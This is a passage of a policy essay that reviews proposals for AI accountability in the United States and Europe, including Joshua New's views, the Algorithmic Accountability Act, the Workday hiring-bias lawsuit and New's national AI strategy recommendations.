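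This is one of the report's better ideas, and federal investigators did examine the Uber crash. They found in 2019 that the software had not been designed to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The finding could help prevent later deaths, but a reviewer might have asked about jaywalkers before Uber put the car on a public road.

Advance checks can fail too. New York City requires employers to get an independent bias audit before they use certain automated hiring tools, and Mills reports penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. But state auditors found in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was ineffective. A requirement to test in advance, like a penalty, depends on a regulator willing to enforce it. But testing produces evidence before anyone complains. That would have helped in the hiring example, because no single rejected woman could have seen the difference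 in pass rates.

### Operators and developers

New and Castro concentrate on operators because they think operators make the most important decisions about an algorithm's effect on society. In the health-care study, however, the manufacturer had decided what the program would predict. Obermeyer's team later worked with the manufacturer on a version that also predicted health, which removed most of the bias. Having the manufacturer correct the program is much quicker than waiting for every hospital to discover the same fault.

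*Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, which Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc wrote for IBM in 2020, gave developers more responsibility. It set out five requirements, which would vary with the risk of a use and with whether a company provided the system, owned it or both. Companies would appoint a senior official for AI ethics, assess each system's risks, tell people when and why AI was being used, make systems explain important decisions, and test for bias.

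Everyone involved in building or using a system would share some responsibility for the last of these, including before the system is sold. Hagemann and Leclerc thought agreed standards could achieve this without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements", so their proposal is less strict than the word "requirements" suggests.

New did not sign this paper, which calls for more explanation than he and Castro did. Hagemann and Leclerc wrote that any system making decisions with potentially significant consequences for individuals "should be able to explain" how and why it reached them, whereas New and Castro opposed general mandates of this kind. Hagemann's involvement is surprising because he and Curt Levey, a lawyer, had warned that transparency might do harm, in an article that New and Castro quoted and that Stapp described as making a similar case to theirs. Hagemann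 and Leclerc still didn't want companies to reveal source code, but they did want operators to tell consumers about confidence measures, procedural regularity and error analysis. New and Castro had mainly treated these as ways for an operator to check its own algorithm.

New signed *A Policymaker's Guide to Foundation Models* (2023) with Montgomery and Rossi. The guide keeps the focus on operators, which IBM calls deployers. The company that builds a foundation model may not know how others will use it. In their summary of the guide, Montgomery and colleagues also ask policymakers to promote transparency, use flexible approaches, distinguish between business models and study emerging risks. Promoting transparency is a weaker request than the mandates New opposed in 2018, so New had not necessarily changed position.

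The best argument for this focus is that risk depends on use. Summarising a restaurant menu and summarising a patient's symptoms are the same technical task, but mistakes in the second are far more dangerous. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and researchers that IBM helped to found, makes this argument in *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, its comments on a report about advanced AI. It also warns that making developers police every use would conflict with the principles of open source, under which anyone may adapt a model.

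That is a good reason not to blame developers for everything their customers do, but they should still test the model itself, because a fault in it can spread to thousands of products whose makers cannot easily find or repair it.

A lawsuit in California is testing whether the maker of hiring software can be liable for discrimination. Derek Mobley, who is black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its software kept him out of more than 100 jobs (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). Judge Rita Lin allowed federal claims to proceed in 2024 on the theory that Workday could be acting as the employers' agent. An employer can't escape discrimination law by handing its screening to a recruitment firm, and Lin saw no reason to treat software differently. The principle of equal treatment could therefore extend liability to a company that New and Castro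 would ordinarily not hold responsible.

Workday's defence is close to New and Castro's position. In filings of 10 November 2026, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each employer chooses which features to switch on and how to set them up, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case, but Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of them. It adds that applicants report the same rejections and unanswered applications from nearly 500 employers that had not enabled the disputed features as from 112 that had.

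These objections are serious, because a rejection doesn't show that software caused it. They also show how hard it is for an applicant to prove anything from outside. The court has not decided whether Workday discriminated, and a hearing on 9 March 2027 will consider whether the applicants can sue as a group. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that a judge has also let claims under California law continue, because Workday has its headquarters there.

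Holding only employers responsible could leave bias undetected, because each employer sees only its own applicants and many have too few to detect it. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, so it is much better placed to look for a pattern across them. The employer still chooses to rely on the result, which is a good reason to hold both Workday and the employer responsible for the parts they control.

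The European Union divides responsibility in roughly this way. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, tell companies that build on them about the models' capabilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

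The Act does not make these developers supervise every use, and it exempts most open-source models from the documentation duties unless they pose the most serious risks. This answers much of the AI Alliance's objection. The EU postponed some duties to December 2027, including those closest to the Workday dispute. These will require companies that sell hiring software in Europe to control the risk of bias before sale and tell employers how to use the software properly.

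## Amending a bill and drafting a national AI strategy

New and Castro's procedure for judging operators relies on existing laws. In April 2019, three Democrats in Congress proposed a new one, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, and that September New criticized the bill and proposed fixes. In December 2018, he had published a plan for federal AI policy in which he called on the government to do much more than show restraint.

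### The bill of 2019

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker introduced the bill, and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced an identical one in the House. According to MacCarthy (2019), in *An Examination of the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019*, it would have covered companies under the FTC's jurisdiction that took in more than $50 million a year or held data on at least a million people or devices. It would also have covered data brokers, companies that trade in information about people who are not their customers, regardless of size. Banks fall outside the FTC's jurisdiction, so the bill would have applied to an online lender but not an ordinary bank.

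The FTC would have had two years to write rules requiring these companies to assess their "high-risk" automated decision systems for accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy and security. Companies would have had to assess new systems before using them, and existing ones as often as the FTC thought necessary. They would also have had to consult outside experts where "reasonably possible" and to "reasonably address" the results, but they could have kept the assessments secret. High-risk databases would have needed assessment only for privacy and security.

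A system was high-risk if it posed a significant risk of biased or unfair decisions, or if it significantly affected people by predicting things like their health or work performance. It was also high-risk if it used information about many people's race, religion, gender or other listed traits, or if it systematically monitored a large public place. The FTC could add criteria.

MacCarthy, who taught at Georgetown University, noticed that the bill did not require source code or explanations. Its sponsors had avoided the two ideas New and Castro most disliked and chosen impact assessments, which New and Castro wanted public agencies to carry out. New still thought the bill fell short.

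### New's five criticisms

In *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act*, New first objects that the bill singles out automated decisions. He repeats the equal-treatment argument of 2018 and adds the worry that a special rule for programs would stigmatise AI. The argument is weaker against requiring assessments than against requiring disclosure, because a lender can test a program on old applications but can't test a loan officer that way. The bill also covered programs that only help a person decide, so a company could not have avoided it by having an employee approve each recommendation.

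The second criticism is that companies update software constantly and can't repeat the assessment every time. The bill let the FTC decide how often companies should reassess existing systems, so the FTC could have excused minor updates. But New is right that the bill gave no guidance on this, and a company would want to know when an update turns an old system into a new one.

New also saw no reason to exempt smaller companies, since they can do serious harm too. His objection overlooks the data brokers, and the threshold of a million people or devices would have covered a small company with a popular app. But a firm that screens tenants for landlords could stay below both thresholds and still prevent many people from renting a home. Large technology companies would probably have welcomed New's criticism, since it would impose the same costs on their smaller rivals.

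Fourth, New wanted companies to publish their assessments, with trade secrets removed. Few consumers would read them, but organisations such as *Consumer Reports* could turn them into simple advice, and companies would then compete to reduce the risks. Although New opposed transparency mandates, this proposal would have companies publish an account of their tests, not their code.

New's last complaint, that the bill defined high risk too broadly, is the most clearly correct. The bill counted any large system with data about gender as high-risk, whatever its purpose, so a clothing shop that recorded its customers' gender to decide how much floor space to give each department would have had to carry out an assessment.

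### The proposed repair

New's first preference was for Congress to study the subject before legislating. If it insisted on going ahead, New suggested a different scheme:

1. The FTC would publish guidance on how to carry out a good impact assessment.
2. Each company would decide for itself whether to do one.
3. If the FTC later found that a company's automated decisions had harmed consumers, a company whose assessment met the guidance would enjoy a presumption of no ill intent. The FTC could also give it a period such as 30 or 60 days to fix the problem.
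4. The FTC could take enforcement action if the company missed the deadline, or if it had never done an adequate assessment.

Suppose an online lender assesses its program properly, and the FTC later finds that the program refuses creditworthy applicants from certain postcodes. If the lender corrects the program within 60 days, it faces no action. The applicants already refused get nothing, an omission also found in New and Castro's 2018 procedure.

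New expected the scheme to give companies a strong incentive to do good assessments. But the presumption of no ill intent would help companies less than it seems to, because intent is not part of the FTC's test for an unfair practice. The incentive would have to come from the extra time. The FTC also can't usually fine a company for a first unfair practice unless the company has broken a specific rule or order. The 2019 bill would have created such a rule, but New's version removes it, so a company that skipped the assessment might risk little more than an order to stop.

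Making assessments optional is also in tension with wanting them published. Congress could resolve part of this by offering the extra time only to companies that publish, although New does not propose it. Even then, companies that expected bad results would stay out, and *Consumer Reports* would have no assessments to read for the programs that most needed attention. Making assessments optional also fits poorly with New's complaint about company size, because the bill, which already exempted most companies, would then bind none.

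New's belief that liability makes companies test their software has some support. MacCarthy describes how Amazon experimented with a program for choosing software engineers, found that it disproportionately rejected women, corrected what it could and then abandoned it. Discrimination law gave Amazon a reason to assess the program, even though no law required an assessment.

That reason is weaker where the law is unclear. MacCarthy asked whether it is illegal to show women fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs, or to sell face recognition that is less accurate for black people. He thought the bill was best read as an instruction to the FTC to settle such questions, though it left the FTC to define bias, discrimination and unfairness. The FTC might even have required that men and women have roughly the same chance of seeing a job advertisement. New's worry about overreach and the sponsors'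 view that existing law left gaps were therefore both reasonable.

In *The Legislation That Targets the Racist Impacts of Tech*, the law professors Kaminski and Selbst (2019) thought the bill was a good start but possibly too weak. They stressed that a designer makes many choices, including what data to train an algorithm on and what question to ask it, and that each leaves room for discrimination. By MacCarthy's account, they wanted stronger enforcement, a clear statement that algorithmic bias is illegal, more public input, and more openness, perhaps through an FTC report that would protect trade secrets. Like New, they wanted the public to learn more, but they disagreed with him about whether to compel companies to do the work. MacCarthy warned that such improvements "might be the enemy of the good", since the bill had no Republican sponsor and little chance of passing even as it stood.

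### Later versions of the bill

The bill died in committee in both chambers, according to the legislation tracker LegiScan (*US SB1108*, 2019; *US HB2231*, 2019). Its sponsors tried again in 2022 with a version that would have created a Bureau of Technology inside the FTC (Hendrix, *Lawmakers Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act*, 2022). Mökander, Juneja and colleagues (2024) judged that version pragmatic on the whole but thought it could be improved.

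MacCarthy had predicted that the bill's ideas were most likely to become law as part of a wider privacy bill. In 2022, a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a privacy bill that included algorithmic impact assessments, which The Nexus of Privacy's *ADPPA's algorithmic impact assessments are too weak to protect civil rights* called a huge milestone despite its criticisms. Congress never passed the privacy bill.

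Wyden and Clarke introduced the latest version in 2025. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) lists eight Senate sponsors, all Democrats, and its page on the House version lists 31 more. Neither bill had left committee by late summer 2026, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

The 2025 bill would meet two of New's criticisms. It concentrates on important decisions in fields such as education, jobs, housing and health care, according to EPIC (2025), so a shop planning its floor space would have nothing to assess. It would also create a public, searchable collection of information about the algorithms behind these decisions, according to PolicyRisk's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*. But assessments would remain compulsory, small companies could still avoid them, and the bill still singles out automated decisions. There is no evidence that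 New influenced these changes, and Kaminski and Selbst had also asked for more openness.

### The case for a national strategy

New's plan for federal policy begins from a fear of losing ground. The United States led the world in AI, wrote New (2018), in *Why the United States Needs a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, but China had attracted 48 percent of global investment in AI start-ups in 2017, against 38 percent for the United States. New did not think American companies could keep the lead unaided, because of four market failures:

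- **Skills and research.** A company that spends years training an employee may lose that person to a competitor. Companies therefore spend less on training and basic research than would be best for society.
- **Uncertainty.** Companies and agencies wait for somebody else to try a new technology. Economists call this the penguin effect, after hungry penguins that each wait for another to find out whether there is a predator in the water.
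- **Benefits to others.** Driverless cars could reduce deaths and congestion for everyone on the road, but their makers can't charge everyone who benefits.
- **Failure to cooperate.** Hospitals and researchers might all gain from pooling their data, yet each has reasons to keep its own.

New described three ways for a government to respond to AI. *Abdication* leaves AI to the market, which New thought was American policy at the time. *Regulation*, which New associated with Europe, tries to constrain the technology. *Facilitation* uses public money, data and purchasing to help people develop and adopt AI. New favoured a mixture with plenty of facilitation, but warned that an overzealous government, such as China's, may back the wrong companies.

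This position is more interventionist than New's work on regulation might suggest, and the argument about research is convincing. The penguin effect looks less serious in hindsight, at least for consumers, since ChatGPT gained a huge number of users within months of its release in 2022 without any federal programme. New's list is also one-sided. It includes benefits that AI companies can't capture but omits harm to outsiders, which is just as much a market failure and which economists commonly use to justify regulation. New acknowledges such harm later in the report, with the example of a parole algorithm, yet accuses supporters of regulation of paying little attention to market failures.

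### The 40 recommendations

New turns this diagnosis into 40 recommendations, which divide as follows.

| Subject | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 7 | Build shared training data, such as a representative set of faces |
| Skills | 4 | Raise the cap on H-1B visas for skilled workers |
| Research | 3 | Increase funding for basic and applied AI research |
| Government use | 14, including 9 on defence | Make it easier for the military to buy AI |
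| Industry | 3 | Write a strategy for each sector |
| Trade | 2 | Oppose foreign demands for source code |
| Regulation | 6 | Reject general transparency mandates |
| Workers | 1 | Reform training and help for displaced workers |

New based his main research figure, a request for at least $200 million more a year, on unmet demand at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American university research. In 2017, the NSF spent $122 million on core AI research and, for lack of money, turned away another $174 million of proposals that it considered competitive or highly competitive. The increase would have covered these proposals with a little to spare.

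New also wanted the NSF to fund at least 1,000 computer science fellowships a year, and to offer five-year awards to up to 1,000 AI researchers if they stayed in universities. Companies were hiring academics faster than universities could replace them. In 2015, Uber hired 40 researchers and scientists from one Carnegie Mellon centre.

The proposal to raise a research tax credit from 14 to 20 percent is less well targeted, because companies would benefit whether or not their research involved AI. The credit applies to research spending above half of a company's average over the previous three years. A company that spends a steady $10 million a year can therefore claim on $5 million, and its credit would rise from $700,000 to $1 million.

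New made one recommendation for workers, which refers readers to an ITIF report, although ITIF estimated that automation was likely to affect 20 percent of American jobs within 15 years. He also wanted the government to fund AI that replaces workers on at least equal terms with AI that assists them, because replacement raises productivity more. The workers replaced could reasonably expect more detail about what would happen to them.

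### Autonomous weapons and privacy

New asked the government to reject a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. By April 2018, 26 countries supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel opposed it. New argued that adversaries would pay little attention to concerns about these weapons and would gain an advantage. He also argued that opposition to military AI would slow progress in civilian AI, since a driverless tank and a driverless transport vehicle share much of their software.

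The point about adversaries is serious, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can check what a drone's software does. The point about shared software is weaker. A treaty could ban weapons that choose their own targets without restricting the software that steers them, just as the chemical weapons treaty allows the chemical industry to operate.

Opponents of these weapons also worry about responsibility. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine. His argument poses a difficulty for New, whose approach to regulation depends on holding an operator accountable. Governments could also stop short of a complete ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 that they ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and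 those that target people, and restrict the rest.

Three of the six recommendations on regulation oppose privacy or antitrust rules that would limit data collection. New wanted Congress to reject broad opt-in requirements, limits on reusing data, duties to erase data or collect no more than necessary, and other rules modelled on the GDPR. He thought such rules would deprive AI of data, and that erasing data could make a system less accurate or even break it.

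New overstates what the GDPR does. Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data, and a company may reuse data for a compatible purpose or, with safeguards, for research. A trained model also normally keeps working after its owner deletes the data it learned from. The GDPR did hurt innovation, however. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and that the number of new ones fell by half.

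Supporters of such rules can answer that nobody can make stolen medical records private again, and that a company that collects less data has less of it to lose.

### Open data and missing data

New's case was stronger for data that the government itself collects. In 2013 the Obama administration told agencies to publish their data unless they had a good reason not to, but a later president could reverse the policy. In *Congress is Stepping Up to Protect Open Data*, New (2016) therefore supported a bill to make the policy law. He argued that nobody can reliably predict which data will prove valuable, so agencies should publish by default, in formats that computers can read, and withhold data only for reasons such as privacy and security. Agencies would also have to list all the data they held, including what they kept private.

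The Center for Data Innovation campaigned for the bill for years. In *Center for Data Innovation and 82 Other Organizations Urge Congressional Action*, New named Amazon Web Services, Oracle and IBM, his later employer, among the bill's supporters. These companies stood to gain from free data, but so did journalists, researchers and small businesses.

Congress passed the bill in December 2018, the same month that New's strategy recommended such a law. The bill was already more than two years old, so the strategy can't have been the cause. The Center's longer campaign may have helped. Castro (2018), in *Congress Passes the OPEN Government Data Act in Major Win*, said the Center was the first organisation to call for comprehensive legislation. President Trump signed the bill in January 2019. It requires agencies to publish data online in machine-readable form and appoint chief data officers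 (SiliconANGLE, 2019).

Publishing data does not help people whom the data leaves out. New calls this gap the data divide, and argues that AI trained on unrepresentative data will serve some communities badly. Companies may not notice the gap, or may not want to pay to fill it. He therefore wanted agencies to collect more data in hard-to-reach communities. He also wanted the standards agency NIST to help build a representative collection of faces for training face recognition. That could reduce the errors face recognition makes with black people, although greater accuracy also makes surveillance more effective.

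The Center for Data Innovation had already applied the same idea to sexual orientation in *10 Steps Congress Can Take to Accelerate Data Innovation*, a 2017 report posted under New's name, though the Center called Castro its lead author. In *Data entry*, New's colleague Greene (2017) explained that federal surveys often left out sexual orientation, so nobody could tell how policies affected gay, bisexual and transgender people. *10 Steps* called for uniform rules for collecting this information, and Greene pointed to a bill under which people would provide it voluntarily.

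Federal agencies expanded this work after an order from President Biden in June 2022, but President Trump halted it in January 2025. The Institute for Women's Policy Research says in *Data Under Threat* that no large Census survey now collects data on sexual orientation or gender identity. According to the Williams Institute's *Impact of Executive Orders on Access to Federal Data* (2025), the government also told agencies to remove web pages that "promote gender ideology", until a court temporarily blocked the instruction. New had hoped a law would protect open data from changes of government, but requiring agencies to publish data does not require them to keep collecting it.

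### Federal policy since the strategy

Ten weeks after New's report, President Trump launched the American AI Initiative by executive order. He directed agencies to prioritize AI in their research, share more data and computing power, and help workers gain technical skills. These measures all resemble New's advice, but the order provided no new money. Before New's report appeared, the White House had already set up a committee on AI in May 2018 and begun revising its research plan that September.

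The National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021, created a White House office to coordinate AI policy. It also authorised about $4.8 billion over five years for AI at the NSF. This was well above what New had requested, but Congress still had to approve the money each year.

Federal policy in 2025 followed some of New's advice and contradicted the rest. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration called for faster adoption across government and the military, better scientific data and the removal of rules that hold AI back. That year's tax law left the research credit at 14 percent but again let companies deduct the full cost of domestic research immediately, reversing a 2017 change that New had criticised. Yet the administration also asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by more than half, which Congress largely refused to do. It also imposed a $100,000 fee on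 many new H-1B visas, although New had wanted more foreign experts to come.

New's strategy had treated falling behind as the main danger, but by September 2026 Washington was debating whether AI was advancing too quickly. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down and that leading AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. These measures were voluntary, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

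Other proposals would impose legal duties. Senators want the FTC to enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). A bipartisan House bill proposes audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). New's strategy, by contrast, directed regulators mainly to the organisations that use AI.
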